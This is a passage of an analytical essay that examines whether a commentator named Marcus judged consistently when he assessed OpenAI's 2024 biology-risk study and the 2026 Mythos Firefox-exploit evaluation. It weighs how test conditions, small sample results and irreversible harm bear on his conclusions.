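Marcus found OpenAI's 2024 biology results alarming, although the press found them reassuring. When Mythos alarmed the press in April 2026, he called the announcement overblown. A hostile reader might conclude that he simply disagrees with whatever AI companies say.

The two conclusions are compatible. Software companies can usually repair a flaw, and victims can often recover from an attack, but nobody can recall a virus, so someone who worries about irreversible harm should be readier to warn about biology. Marcus also believed in 2023 that mediocre AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so he could fear the misuse of a model without being impressed by it. In both cases he read past the company's summary and found something important in the footnotes, a questionable correction in one and a missing sandbox in the other.

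Marcus treats test conditions less evenly. He objected that the Firefox test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's defenses. The biology study was also easier than a real attack, since participants only had to write answers, not grow anything. Marcus didn't raise that objection in 2024. He argued instead that the study might understate the danger, because real attackers could work in groups, take more time and learn by trial and error. Both points about the biology study are true, but one suggests it overstated the danger and the other suggests it understated it, so he needed to weigh them against each other.

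He also gave a lot of weight to small numbers when they were worrying, such as the few experts who passed one task with GPT-4. Yet he gave little weight to Mythos's enormous lead over the older model at writing Firefox exploits, even though the missing sandbox can't explain that lead.

Marcus's remark about GPT-5, that a weak result for one model is no guarantee about the next, also applies to Mythos. The gap between its test and a real browser was no guarantee about what its successors could do. Marcus seems to have seen this, since he told his readers only that they need not panic "just yet".
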